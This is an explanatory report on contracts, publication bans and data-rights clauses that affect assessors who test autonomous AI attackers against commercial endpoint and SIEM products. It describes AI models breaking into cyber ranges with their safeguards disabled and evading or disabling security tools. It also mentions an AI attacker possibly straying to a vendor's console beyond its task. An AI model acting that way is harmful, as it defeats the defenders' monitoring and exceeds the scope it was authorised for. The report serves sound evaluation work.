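# License terms and vendor agreements for testing AI attackers against commercial security products

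## Why AI intrusion tests need commercial security products, and which contracts apply

A cyber range is an isolated network of computers on which people can run attacks safely. Security teams have long trained on ranges, and government institutes, AI laboratories, contractors and university groups ("assessors" from here on) now also use them to measure how far an AI model can break into a network on its own. Most companies that an attacker would target run commercial software meant to catch intruders, but many ranges contain little or none of it. An assessor who wants to add this software to a range has to buy or borrow it, and it comes with contracts. Some of these contracts forbid the test, and others allow it but forbid publishing the results.

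The software is mostly endpoint products and SIEM (security information and event management) systems. An endpoint product runs on each laptop and server, records what happens there, raises alerts and may block an attack. Vendors often sell it as EDR (endpoint detection and response). Its activity records, called telemetry, include which programs started, which files they changed and which machines they contacted. Many endpoint products send telemetry to the vendor's cloud, where part of the detection takes place. A SIEM collects logs from many machines and searches them together, so it can find patterns that no single machine's log would reveal. For example, the same failed login on forty servers within a minute probably means somebody is trying stolen passwords.

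### What a test without defenders leaves open

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organization, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into the simulated company in every completed run. Zero Energy had no planted way in and was much harder than The Last Ones, an earlier AISI range with 32 attack steps and a deliberately planted route. AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts.

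*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with three separate Active Directory forests, one each for corporate, management and research systems. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and machines, and a forest is its outermost administrative boundary. The network's defenses included endpoint protection, one central login for many services, a separate machine reserved for administrators' most sensitive work, and signed or encrypted internal traffic. Each model started on an attack machine with network access but no domain credentials. It had to recover the password hash of the built-in Administrator account in the research domain, which would give it control of the Windows systems there.

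GPT-6.2 Astra managed this in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). A router misconfiguration helped both models by letting them fake connections from inside the range and reach protected services without first compromising an outward-facing machine.

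AISI ran automated endpoint protection but had no security operations center (the team that watches alerts) and no human or AI responder. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) concludes that the test gives no evidence about whether a model could avoid detection on a live network. That is nearly right, though the endpoint protection evidently did not stop the attacks. It may have raised no alerts or hundreds, and the outcome would have been the same because nobody was there to read them. The timing of alerts matters in attacks this long. An alert in the first hour of a 15-hour attack would give a competent team about 14 hours to cut the intruder off, while one in the fourteenth hour would be close to useless.

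Outsiders also cannot tell which software failed to stop the models. AISI names no detection tool in the abstract of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Zorz, who drew on the report itself, lists "endpoint protection" without naming a product or vendor, and does not mention a SIEM. The phrase could mean anything from the antivirus program that ships with Windows to a full commercial EDR product with every option turned on. A security chief therefore cannot use the result to judge whether their company's own product would have done better.

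Some of this follows from how people build ranges. AISI turned off several virtualization-based Windows protections, including Credential Guard, because they worked badly on nested virtual machines. It also cut off internet access throughout, as Thesis9 noted, and kept the whole network on its own premises, which AISI called unusual at a time when most organizations use cloud-based security tools. A product that runs part of its detection in the vendor's cloud loses that part on a sealed network. To test it fairly, the assessor has to open a narrow, monitored path from the range to the vendor, which takes engineering work and starts giving the vendor data about the test.

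Before Zero Energy, AISI acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tooling and "alert penalties", which are deductions from a model's score for setting off alarms. Without these penalties, a model that sets off every alarm scores the same as an equally successful one that sets off none. The missing defences matter little for ranking models by raw skill at breaking in, and an undefended range is cheaper and easier to repeat. But they make the score much less reliable for predicting what would happen to a defended company.

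Some testers treat evasion as a separate skill. The security firm Irregular gives models short, self-contained tasks in network attack, vulnerability research and evasion. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 20 of the 22 tasks across all three domains at least once. But short tasks are a poor guide to how a model would perform against a whole network, and general success at evasion does not show that a model can evade a particular product.

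Even with a security product installed, defenders may not act on signs of an attack. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) once had its own team of human attackers break into a critical infrastructure organization. The defenders found evidence of the team's early activity but failed to act on it promptly. They had also relied too heavily on endpoint products and put too little protection at the network layer, according to CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*. An assessor therefore has to decide before the test starts whether "detected" means that the product recorded the activity, that it raised an alert, or that a person saw the alert and acted on it.

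Free tools may be enough for studying how an AI attacker behaves when it is being monitored. Wazuh does much of what a SIEM does and some of what an endpoint product does, and open-source licenses generally don't restrict testing or publication. But commercial vendors keep their detection rules secret and change them constantly, so assessors can't draw conclusions from a Wazuh result about the product a given hospital or bank has bought, and need to test that product itself.

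### A nonprofit with 2,000 machines

For example, a small nonprofit might want to run such a test on a range of 40 hosts (real or virtual computers). It would run 50 copies of the range at once for ten days, with an AI attacker in each, and then publish detection rates for named products. The detection rate is the share of attempts in which a product raised an alert before the attacker reached its goal.

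Using 50 copies makes the estimate of a product's detection rate more precise. If a product caught the attacker in 9 of 12 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate would run from about 47% to 91%, too wide to separate a mediocre product from an excellent one. With 38 of 50, nearly the same proportion, the interval narrows to roughly 63% to 86%, which is still wide but good enough to publish. Ten days, or 240 hours, is enough time to run an attempt as slow as GPT-6 Astra's median in every copy, then rebuild and run another round with a different product.

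Running 50 copies of a 40-host test environment makes statistical sense, but the order looks odd to a vendor's sales department. It covers 2,000 machines, about as many as a mid-sized company has, for only a week and a half. Standard contracts are not written for such a short deployment, or for a customer that has no business to protect, intends to attack every machine, and wants to publish how the product performed.

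### The contracts

The nonprofit may have agreed to four or five documents, and read only one of them, by the time its first endpoint product is running.

Of the contracts that apply, a testing team is most likely to have seen the standard end-user license, which is the vendor's permission to install and run the software. Because the vendor owns the copyright, it can attach conditions to that permission, such as limits on the number of machines and the purpose of use. The license often also includes a publication ban, which forbids disclosing test results without the vendor's consent. The customer accepts the license by clicking a button or signing an order form that refers to it.

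Cloud service terms govern the part of the product that runs on the vendor's computers, including the console where alerts appear and the storage that holds the telemetry. Many vendors combine these terms with the license in a single subscription agreement. The terms determine what the vendor may do with the telemetry, which in these tests is a detailed record of an AI model's attack techniques. They also typically forbid attacks on the service itself. An AI attacker that finds the product's credentials on a compromised host might well try the vendor's console next, and the nonprofit would be responsible even if it hadn't intended that.

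An acceptable-use policy is usually a short web page listing forbidden conduct, such as spreading malware or probing systems without authorization. The main contract makes it binding by reference, and the vendor can often change it by posting a new version. Vendors write these policies with abusive customers in mind, but the wording may also cover researchers.

The nonprofit would probably breach the terms of a free trial from the first day, even though its ten-day test would fit within a typical 30-day trial. Trial terms usually let a prospective customer evaluate the product on a limited number of machines to decide whether to buy it, but the nonprofit has 2,000 machines and is not deciding whether to buy. The terms may also treat what the user learns about the product as confidential, and that duty can continue after the trial ends.

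Many vendors sell through resellers, which adds a reseller contract covering price, quantity, delivery and payment. The right to use the software still comes from the vendor's license, which the reseller ordinarily has no power to change. If the reseller's account manager emails permission to publish test results, that permission ordinarily does not bind the vendor.

Finally, the nonprofit and the vendor may have negotiated and signed an agreement for this test. It might be a research license, which permits testing and usually publication on stated conditions, or a cooperation agreement, under which the vendor also supplies products, staff or advice on configuration. This agreement can override the other documents if the parties wrote it to do so.

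None of these binds anyone outside the deal, so a security vendor cannot waive another company's terms. If the nonprofit rents its 2,000 machines from a cloud provider, that provider has its own rules on simulated attacks. The developer of the AI model has rules too. Thesis9 reported that OpenAI reserves the version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cyber refusals for approved security users in a program called Daybreak, and still monitors their use.

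### Which contract prevails

Most business contracts answer this in an order-of-precedence clause, which ranks the documents in case they conflict. The details vary from vendor to vendor, but a common ranking, from strongest to weakest, is:

1. a negotiated agreement or amendment that both sides signed;
2. the order form;
3. terms for the particular product or for a trial of it;
4. the general license or subscription agreement;
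5. policies and documentation on the vendor's website.

The ranking omits the reseller contract because that contract is between different parties, so it neither overrides nor yields to the vendor's documents. Some vendors use a different ranking. A vendor may put its data-protection terms at the top, or provide that an order form changes the license only where it names the clause it changes. The nonprofit has to read the ranking clause in every document that has one, because two documents can each include a clause that puts that document first.

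If no clause settles the point, courts in the United States and England generally try to read the documents together so that each keeps some effect. If that fails, they tend to prefer specific wording to general, and negotiated terms to one party's standard terms. A later agreement between the same parties on the same subject usually displaces an earlier one. Judges apply these guidelines with some freedom, so a nonprofit with a small legal budget should not rely on them.

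The most common mistake is to assume that a signed, specific letter overrides license terms it doesn't address. Suppose a vendor's standard license bans publication, and the vendor signs a letter that permits a nonprofit to "test the product against AI-driven attacks" in its range for ten days. The letter overrides the license on testing but doesn't mention publication. The nonprofit can obey both documents by testing the product without publishing the results, so the publication ban still applies.

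A standard license accepted after the letter is signed can also override it. This can happen when an engineer installs the product and clicks "I accept", possibly once for each copy of the range. The vendor can then argue that the click was the later agreement. It can also point to an entire-agreement clause in the license, which says that the license replaces every earlier understanding between the parties. A judge might well reject the argument because the parties negotiated the letter and only clicked through the license, but one sentence in the letter can prevent this dispute by stating that no online or click-through terms, whether accepted before or after signature, change the agreement.

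The letter also has to come from the company that is party to the contract, since large vendors contract through subsidiaries, and from someone with authority to sign for that company. It should cover any contractor who builds or runs the range. It should also name the documents it overrides, and the nonprofit should keep a dated copy of each, because the vendor may change the acceptable-use policy on its website between the signing and the test.

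## Finding the license clauses that restrict testing and publication

The publication ban started with a dispute over databases. In 1981 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was finishing an experimental database machine called DIRECT and wanted to measure its speed. No standard test existed, so he wrote one with two colleagues, Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill. They ran it on several databases, including commercial ones, and published the results, naming the products. eWeek later recounted that Oracle's database had been very slow.

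In *The Wisconsin Benchmark*, DeWitt attributed the test's popularity mainly to those names. Vendors published new numbers to claim that their own products were best, and their rivals then had to release numbers too. Over the following years, the vendors fixed the weaknesses the test had exposed, and the large speed differences of 1983 disappeared. Two follow-up benchmarks each covered only one system, to avoid another fight. Vendors ignored them, and DeWitt later considered the caution a mistake.

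The chief executive of one vendor complained repeatedly to the chair of DeWitt's department. DeWitt told eWeek that Larry Ellison, who ran Oracle, had called the chair. Dan Luu's *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired* repeats a story, which it labels hearsay, that Ellison tried to get DeWitt fired and then stopped Oracle from hiring Wisconsin graduates. Oracle added a license term that forbade publishing benchmarks of its database. Other database vendors copied the term, which became known as the DeWitt clause.

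Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) gives the clause as a main reason database comparisons so often hide the products' names. According to Cube's *DeWitt Clause or Can You Benchmark a Database*, some people don't run a test at all if they can't publish the results. So a buyer can infer very little about a product's quality from a lack of published tests.

### Three forms of the ban

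A flat ban forbids publication and includes no procedure for requesting permission. Under Palo Alto Networks' *End User License Agreement* (2025), customers may not "disclose, publish or otherwise make publicly available" any benchmark, performance or comparison test of its products. The company can waive the ban in a signed agreement, as it can any of its terms, but the license gives the nonprofit no procedure for requesting a waiver.

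Other vendors forbid publication without their consent. Endpoint vendor Trellix's *End User License Agreement* (2026) bans publishing tests or analysis of its software "except with Our prior written permission". Microsoft has long required such consent for its SQL Server database. *The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause* (Moran, 2003) quotes a version that required Microsoft's written approval before a customer disclosed benchmark results to anyone, and Brent Ozar's *The DeWitt Clause* quotes nearly the same wording from a later release. A customer who posted *DeWitt Clause* on Google's developer forum read Google Cloud's service terms as requiring written consent to publish tests of one of its databases.

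In practice, a consent clause can be almost as restrictive as a flat ban. None of the wording quoted here sets a deadline for the vendor's answer or limits its reasons for refusing. If the nonprofit asks after the test, the vendor can let it publish a detection rate of 95% but not one of 40%. Readers would then see only the flattering results, which might mislead them more than seeing none.

The third form permits publication on conditions. Some vendors require the tester to publish enough detail for others to repeat the test. Others want the right to test the tester's products in return. Small Datum's *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (2020) quoted Amazon Web Services terms that let Amazon benchmark the customer's products and publish the results, even if those products' licenses forbade it. Databricks adopted a similar condition after it published benchmark results for a rival, Snowflake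 (Small Datum, 2021).

The vendor's right to test the licensee's products in return doesn't affect the nonprofit, because it has no product. An AI laboratory might hesitate to accept this term, since the vendor could then test the laboratory's models and publish the results regardless of the laboratory's own terms.

Some database companies have dropped their benchmarking bans, including SingleStore, which explained the change in *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Greater Transparency in Benchmarking*. PlanetScale's former ban was in its acceptable-use policy, according to Dicken's *Transparency in benchmarking*, so a customer who read only the license would have missed it.

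### What four security vendors' terms contain

The nonprofit should search each license for "benchmark", "performance", "efficacy", "competitive", "internal" and "third party". Searching for "benchmark" alone would miss the ban in SentinelOne's *Singularity Platform Terms*, which never uses that word but forbids disclosing "any performance information or analysis". The nonprofit should then read the definitions, because a defined term can restrict a test more than the list of prohibitions does.

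The table compares the public terms of three endpoint vendors and one SIEM vendor. The SentinelOne row combines the platform terms with the *Master Subscription Agreement*, which covers confidentiality, data and liability. The other rows draw on the Palo Alto Networks license, CrowdStrike's *Terms and Conditions* and Splunk's *General Terms* (2025).

| Vendor and version | Publishing results | Competitive use | Hostile testing | Data rights |
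|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, undated | Forbids publishing performance data | Bars competitors from using or viewing the product; bars "competitive benchmarking", except comparisons for the customer's own security | Bars stress tests, circumventing the product's functions and using it to develop malware | CrowdStrike may use records of commands, scripts and network activity, and does not treat them as the customer's confidential information |
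| SentinelOne, platform terms of May 14, 2026, and master agreement of October 8, 2026 | Forbids publishing performance information or disclosing it to any third party | Bars using or testing the product to build a competing one | Bars efficacy tests, except by a prospective buyer in coordination with SentinelOne; bars attempts to circumvent the product | SentinelOne owns detections, telemetry and malicious code related to its product or the customer's environment |
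| Palo Alto Networks, February 2025 | Forbids disclosing or publishing benchmark, performance or comparison tests | No clause on competitors; limits use to the customer's internal purposes | No clause on malware or simulated attacks; bars interfering with the cloud services | Palo Alto Networks may use logs, telemetry and suspicious files to improve products, develop new ones and research threats |
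| Splunk, February 14, 2025 | No ban in the list of use limits | Bars testing "for competitive purposes" and using the product to develop or test a competing one | No clause on malware or simulated attacks in the list of use limits | Splunk collects usage data, which excludes the customer's own content |

Splunk's list no longer includes the ban found in an older, undated Splunk license, which forbade customers from disclosing the results of any benchmark or "other evaluation" to any third party. Before publishing, the nonprofit still has to check Splunk's confidentiality clause and the extra terms for individual products, which Splunk (2026) last updated in August.

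The version matters for the other vendors too. CrowdStrike's terms are undated and still refer to the EU-US Privacy Shield, a data-transfer arrangement that the EU's highest court struck down in 2020. Before relying on them, the nonprofit should ask CrowdStrike which version will apply to its order. SentinelOne's version history lists revisions to its master agreement in May, June and October 2026. SentinelOne can revise the agreement on its own, and continued use counts as acceptance, so the terms could change during a test.

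The nonprofit might also want to include products from Microsoft, Google, Elastic and Sophos. It should fill in the same four columns for each product from the terms attached to its quote, because one product's license may not match another's. For example, Microsoft's SQL Server clause doesn't determine what a customer may publish about Defender, its endpoint product, or Sentinel, its SIEM.

### Reading CrowdStrike's clause 3.3(ix)

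Suppose the nonprofit buys 2,000 CrowdStrike licenses on the terms in the table and signs nothing else. Clause 3.3(ix) covers testing and publication in one sentence. Its parts have different effects on running the test, sharing the results privately and publishing them.

**Running the test.** The clause first bars "any stress tests", which the terms do not define. Engineers normally use the term to mean overloading a system to see when it fails. CrowdStrike's cloud operators might see two thousand machines reporting break-ins at once as a stress test, although the company serves much larger customers. CrowdStrike could also argue that an AI attacker stress-tests the product's detection, but that stretches the ordinary meaning.

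The clause then bars "competitive benchmarking or analysis". "Competitive" more likely describes both words than just "benchmarking", because otherwise the clause would ban all analysis, even a customer's study of its own alerts. "Competitive" might mean tests by a competitor, or tests that compare competing products. The exception at the end of the clause supports the second meaning, because it lets customers compare CrowdStrike's products with others for their "Internal Use". CrowdStrike would hardly need that exception if the clause didn't restrict comparisons.

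The nonprofit plans to compare named products, so it needs the exception, but it probably doesn't qualify. CrowdStrike defines Internal Use as use for the customer's "own internal information security purposes" and excludes use for anybody else's benefit. The nonprofit could compare three products in a range if it were choosing software for its own office laptops and keeping the results private, but it wants to inform the public. Testing only CrowdStrike's product would avoid the benchmarking restriction but not this problem, because clause 3.2 limits the entire license to Internal Use.

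**Sharing results privately.** The clause forbids customers to "publish" performance data, which in the ordinary sense does not include emailing a detection rate to one government institute. Other clauses still restrict most private sharing of this kind. Sharing results for the institute's benefit falls outside Internal Use. Clause 3.3(xi) bars the nonprofit from helping anyone else do what it may not do itself, such as publish the detection rate. The confidentiality section also forbids passing on non-public information that the nonprofit should recognize as confidential.

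The nonprofit could reply that 38 detections in 50 attempts is its own measurement and contains nothing CrowdStrike disclosed. CrowdStrike could answer that the nonprofit got the number by counting alerts in a console that only customers can open. The nonprofit has a fair argument for publishing the number but a much weaker one for publishing the text of the alerts.

Small differences in wording can determine whether a clause covers private disclosure. SentinelOne forbids disclosing performance information "to any third party", which rules out even private emails. Palo Alto Networks forbids customers to "disclose" tests, but the words "otherwise make publicly available" suggest that it meant public disclosure. A nonprofit that wants to brief a government privately should ask before relying on that reading.

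**Publishing results.** The ban on publishing "any performance data" is the clearest part of the clause. It isn't limited to "competitive" data, and the exception covers comparing products but not publishing the comparison. A report that gives CrowdStrike a detection rate of 76% would breach it. Calling the product "Product A" might make a complaint less likely, but the figure would still be performance data about CrowdStrike's product. The nonprofit also can't wait for the subscription to end and then publish, because clause 3.3 survives termination under the terms.

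In 2017, CrowdStrike asked a US court to block a review of its Falcon product by the testing company NSS Labs, but the court refused, according to The Register's *SaaS-y security outfit CrowdStrike falls out of love with test lab* (2017).

### Other clauses that can catch an assessor

Even with a vendor's permission to publish results, the nonprofit may be unable to publish the evidence for them. Under SentinelOne's master agreement, prices, the agreement itself and information that a customer gains by using the product are all confidential. A letter that allowed the nonprofit to publish detection rates might therefore not cover screenshots, rule names or the text of alerts. Readers need some of this evidence to judge a result, because an alert that names the stolen administrator account and one that reports an "unusual process" would both count as detections, though the first is far more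 useful.

The duty of confidentiality lasts for three years after SentinelOne's agreement ends, and longer for trade secrets. If the parties disagree about whether an exception applies, the one that received the information must prove that it does by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than US courts apply in most civil disputes.

CrowdStrike's definitions could have a similar effect even without the confidentiality section. Under them, the product includes the detections it generates. Clause 3.3 forbids customers to "publicly display" any portion of the product, so a screenshot of an alert in a research paper might be a breach.

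#### Reverse engineering and malicious code

All four vendors forbid reverse engineering, which means taking software apart to learn how it works. An AI attacker may do this without being told to. If it finds an endpoint product on a compromised server, it might read the product's files to learn what activity is monitored, or try to disable the product. CrowdStrike also bars circumventing its product's functions, and SentinelOne bars "any action in an effort to circumvent" its platform. An attacker whose task includes avoiding detection would breach SentinelOne's terms on every attempt, whether or not it succeeded.

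The nonprofit could instruct the model to leave the security product alone, but the detection rate would then probably come out too high, because real intruders don't follow license terms. The nonprofit therefore needs the vendor's permission for these attacks if the result is to mean much.

SentinelOne allows efficacy tests only "in coordination with SentinelOne" and by customers who are considering a subscription. The nonprofit is not considering one, so it would not qualify even if SentinelOne's staff informally offered to help. A separate agreement overrides the master agreement only if SentinelOne has signed it and it expressly replaces specific terms. SentinelOne offers prospective customers its own kit of malware samples, which they can run on an isolated network connected only to SentinelOne's management server. Testing with these vendor-chosen samples would not show how the product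 handles an AI model that changes its approach after each failure.

Another SentinelOne restriction bars customers from using the platform to "store, transmit, or test for" viruses and other harmful code. Read literally, this would stop customers from using an antivirus product to look for viruses, which SentinelOne can't have intended. A court would probably read the restriction more narrowly, but the nonprofit would rather have its own agreement expressly permit malicious code in the range.

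#### Testing on someone else's behalf

Assessors often work for someone else, as when a contractor runs a range for a government institute or a university group tests a model under an agreement with its developer. CrowdStrike's Internal Use definition excludes this work because the test would benefit someone other than the customer. Palo Alto Networks limits its cloud services to "securing Customer's infrastructure", and Splunk forbids using its software to process or monitor a third party's systems, networks or application data. If the institute owns the range and the contractor holds the Splunk license, the contractor would breach Splunk's restriction just by collecting the logs.

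The simplest arrangement is for the organization that owns the range to hold the license and bring in the contractor to help. The four vendors allow outside contractors under various conditions, but CrowdStrike restricts free evaluations to the customer's own employees. A nonprofit that hired a company to build its range could not let that company's engineers use a CrowdStrike evaluation copy.

#### Training AI on the product's output

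A laboratory could use security alerts to train a defensive model to recognize suspicious activity, or reward an attacking model for every step that triggers no alert. The CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks documents contain no clause about customers training AI on the products' output, but older, more general clauses may restrict it. CrowdStrike excludes "the development of any product or service" from Internal Use. Palo Alto Networks forbids creating derivative works from its products' "methodology, analysis, or results", and a lawyer could argue that a model trained on thousands of its alerts is such a work.

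This affects even a nonprofit that doesn't plan to train anything, because it may want to publish its logs so that others can check the results. Once the logs are public, anyone can train on them. A vendor that is happy to have its detection rate published might still object to releasing a complete record of what its product detects and misses.

#### Suspension and liability

Because much of an endpoint product runs in the vendor's cloud, the vendor can turn it off remotely. CrowdStrike may suspend access immediately if it believes a customer poses a significant threat to its service or has breached clause 3.3, though it promises reasonable efforts to give notice first. Palo Alto Networks may do so if it reasonably believes the customer is using the product in a way its documentation does not cover and is likely to cause harm. SentinelOne can end the contract on similar grounds without a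 refund.

To the vendor, the nonprofit's range would look like a new customer whose 2,000 machines were all compromised in the same week. An analyst who didn't know about the test might reasonably suspend the account. If that happened on day four, the attempts still running in the 50 copies would be against a product that no longer worked properly, and the nonprofit would have to discard them. The vendor's monitoring staff need to know about the test in advance, even if the sales department has already agreed to it.

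SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks both cap what a customer can owe them, but remove the cap if the customer breaches their use restrictions. Both contracts still exclude claims for indirect losses such as lost profits and goodwill, which are the losses a vendor would most likely suffer from a bad test result. SentinelOne's agreement also requires the loser of a lawsuit to pay the winner's reasonable legal fees, which could cost a small nonprofit more than the damages.

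### AI laboratories as competitors

Competitive-use clauses originally kept rival security companies from studying each other's products. They may now affect AI laboratories that supply models for security work, as OpenAI does through Daybreak.

CrowdStrike defines a competitor as anyone in the business of "developing, distributing, or commercializing" internet security products or services similar to or competitive with its own. CrowdStrike's *Terms and Conditions* (2024), a dated copy filed for UK government buyers, has the same definition. A laboratory that sold an AI agent for investigating alerts would probably meet it, since CrowdStrike sells services that do the same work. It is less clear whether the definition covers a laboratory that sells a general-purpose model which some customers use for security. The definition depends on the company's business, and the laboratory could say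 that its business is selling general models. That argument will become less convincing as laboratories release more products for security teams.

The definition of a competitor can also change between products from the same vendor. CrowdStrike's *Terms and Conditions for Humio Self-Hosted Product*, which govern a log-management system, also count companies that sell log management as competitors. A contractor that sells log storage might be free to work with CrowdStrike's endpoint product but not with Humio.

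A laboratory that counts as a competitor still faces restrictions if it leaves the testing to the nonprofit. CrowdStrike prohibits its customers from authorizing a competitor to "use or view" the product or its documentation, so the nonprofit could not give the laboratory's engineers a console login or let them watch the alerts over a video call. If the attacking model runs on the laboratory's servers, everything it reads in the range passes through them, including any CrowdStrike files it opens on a compromised machine. CrowdStrike could argue that the nonprofit had let a competitor view its product. The argument is untested and somewhat strained, but the nonprofit can avoid it by getting CrowdStrike's written agreement to the laboratory's role.

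Other vendors' restrictions depend more on the purpose of the work than on who does it. SentinelOne forbids using or testing its platform to build a competing product, and Trellix bars using its software to try to develop similar, competing software. A laboratory that only measured its attacking model would comply with both clauses, but it might breach them if it then used the results to improve a defensive model that it sells. Splunk's ban on testing "for competitive purposes" is vaguer. A nonprofit with nothing to sell has a good argument that the ban doesn't apply to it, but a laboratory that sells a security product would have to show that its safety team ran the test for other reasons. Keeping the results away from its product teams would help.

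### What telemetry reveals about an unreleased model

Laboratories often ask assessors to test a model before its release, under an agreement to keep the model's abilities confidential. An endpoint product's telemetry would send the model's commands and scripts to the product's vendor. A skilled analyst could work out from these which techniques the model uses most, how quickly it recovers from a failure and how far its attacks get. If the model has found a previously unknown vulnerability, the vendor may learn of it before the laboratory has read its own logs.

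The vendors' terms offer less protection than the nonprofit might expect. CrowdStrike generally treats a customer's data as confidential, but excludes two categories. Threat Actor Data covers malware, commands and techniques potentially related to unauthorized third parties. Execution Profile/Metric Data covers commands, scripts and network telemetry no matter who produced them, so the nonprofit would gain little by arguing that its attacker is authorized. CrowdStrike leaves out information that identifies the customer, but a list of the model's commands may be sensitive even without the nonprofit's name on it.

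SentinelOne's agreement goes further and reserves all rights in "System Data", which includes telemetry, detections and malicious code relating to its product or to the environment where the customer uses it. Under this wording, SentinelOne might own an attack program that an unreleased model wrote during the test. The laboratory never signed the agreement and could dispute this, but the nonprofit would then face competing claims from both.

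Palo Alto Networks may use what it calls Systems Data to develop new products and research threats, though it promises to treat the data confidentially. It also promises not to train generative AI on data that identifies the customer, but this doesn't cover Systems Data with the identifying details removed. A vendor could therefore train a model on records of attacks by a laboratory's unreleased model, which few laboratories would want.

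The same flow of data can spoil the test. An analyst at the vendor who studied the first day's attacks could write a rule that catches them on the second. The detection rate might then rise from 40% to 80% over ten days even though the attacker had not changed. If a nonprofit pooled all its attempts, it would report a rate in between, which would not describe either the product ordinary customers had on the first day or the improved one. The nonprofit should record the product's version and the time of every attempt, and check whether later attempts were detected more often than earlier ones.

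A self-hosted SIEM exposes less to the vendor. Splunk's usage data excludes the customer's content, so the logs of an attack can stay inside the range. For an unreleased model, the nonprofit could start with a self-hosted SIEM and add a cloud-connected endpoint product after the release, when the model's behavior is less secret. But then it wouldn't learn how well the endpoint product performs against the model until after the release, and the laboratory may have wanted that result to decide whether to release the model.

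## Judging whether a publication ban can be enforced

Two US disputes are the best-known precedents on publishing tests of security software, but neither led to a ruling on whether a vendor can forbid customers to publish results. New York State won the first in 2003 because the vendor had worded its ban deceptively. In the second, the testing company NSS Labs defeated CrowdStrike's attempt to block a report in 2017, but retracted the results two years later. The nonprofit can use both cases to anticipate what a vendor might try and how a judge might respond, but it can't rely on either as permission to publish.

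### People v. Network Associates

In July 1999 the online magazine Network World Fusion published a comparison of six firewalls, including Gauntlet, made by Network Associates, which also sold McAfee antivirus software. The magazine had apparently asked Network Associates for permission and gone ahead after being refused. Gauntlet's results were unsatisfactory, and Network Associates protested, quoting a notice printed on many of its disks and posted on its download page.

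*The People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc*, the judge's opinion on FindLaw, reproduces the notice. In it, the company told customers to read the license in the box and then listed "other rules and regulations" for installing the software. These rules prohibited customers from disclosing benchmark results to anyone without the company's written approval, or publishing reviews without its consent.

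Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, investigated the company. In September 2001 its lawyers wrote to him that it had dropped the notice, never enforced it and never withheld consent for a review. Spitzer's office found similar wording still in use in January 2002. It also found a license printed in September 2001 that restricted publishing benchmark results. Spitzer sued under New York's laws against fraud and deceptive business practices.

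His case relied on a mismatch between the notice and the license. The license in the box contained neither restriction, and its entire-agreement clause made it the whole contract. The state argued that the phrase "rules and regulations" would lead customers to believe that a law or the license stopped them from publishing. Network Associates replied that nobody had shown that any customer was misled, and that the phrase plainly referred to the rules printed below it.

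Judge Marilyn Shafer agreed with the company about the plain meaning but still ruled for the state, which only had to show that the wording could deceive customers. Customers who read the license, as the notice instructed, would find no such restrictions there and might reasonably conclude that an outside authority had imposed them.

Shafer permanently barred Network Associates from selling software with the notice. She also ordered it to tell the attorney general 30 days before using any other language that restricted publishing tests or reviews. The state had asked for a penalty of 50 cents per violation, but Shafer postponed ruling on it until the company stated under oath how many copies it had sold with the notice.

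The state had also argued that the ban was illegal however the company worded it. Shafer did not rule that broadly, as *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (FindLaw, 2003), written by three lawyers, notes. It advises vendors to keep all their documents for a product consistent. The bans in CrowdStrike's and Palo Alto Networks' terms are inside the contract, so a customer would struggle to call them deceptive. Shafer's court, the New York Supreme Court, is also a trial court, so other judges don't have to follow her decision. The nonprofit could use her reasoning mainly against a vendor that announced a ban on its website but left it out of a contract with an entire-agreement clause.

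### CrowdStrike's suit against NSS Labs

In April 2016 CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs to test Falcon, its endpoint product, and report the results privately. CrowdStrike thought the testing was inaccurate, and NSS ran more tests. According to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019), one concern was that legitimate applications such as Skype had shown up as malicious. While the companies were discussing a third round, NSS announced that it would also include Falcon in a public comparison.

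CrowdStrike refused to take part, so NSS got the software through a reseller. In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc* (2018), in the US District Court for the District of Delaware, CrowdStrike alleged that NSS paid David Thomason of Thomason Technologies to find a company that would order a trial license for Falcon. The purchase order named Thomason's client, Constellation, as the customer and Thomason as the party to bill. CrowdStrike said that neither was going to pay and that the login details were always meant for NSS. These claims never went to trial.

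CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs on February 10, 2017, asking the court to stop NSS from publishing anything about Falcon or using it in any public test, and to make NSS return or destroy the software. NSS planned to present its report four days later at the RSA Conference, a large security industry event. The judge refused the request on February 13 and NSS published the next day, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Sues NSS Labs to Prevent Publication of Test Results* (2017). In the report, NSS ranked Falcon 12th of 13 products and gave it a "caution" rating, according to Orange County Business Journal's *CrowdStrike's Effort to Block Industry Report Fails*.

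#### Why the judge refused

A US company that wants a court to block something before trial has to show that it will probably win the case and that, without the order, it would suffer harm that money can't repair. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.* (2017), the US District Court for the District of Delaware found against CrowdStrike on all four points.

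The first of CrowdStrike's three legal claims was that NSS had broken the contract for the private test, which barred NSS from keeping CrowdStrike's confidential information to perform a public test. The judge was not convinced that NSS had used any of that information. NSS might have broken its promise to return or destroy the software, but money could compensate CrowdStrike for that.

CrowdStrike's second claim was that NSS had induced Constellation to break Falcon's standard terms, which prohibited third-party use and competitive analysis. NSS said it never had to click through those terms. The judge saw no evidence that NSS knew of Constellation's contract, and added that any breach had already happened and could no longer be prevented.

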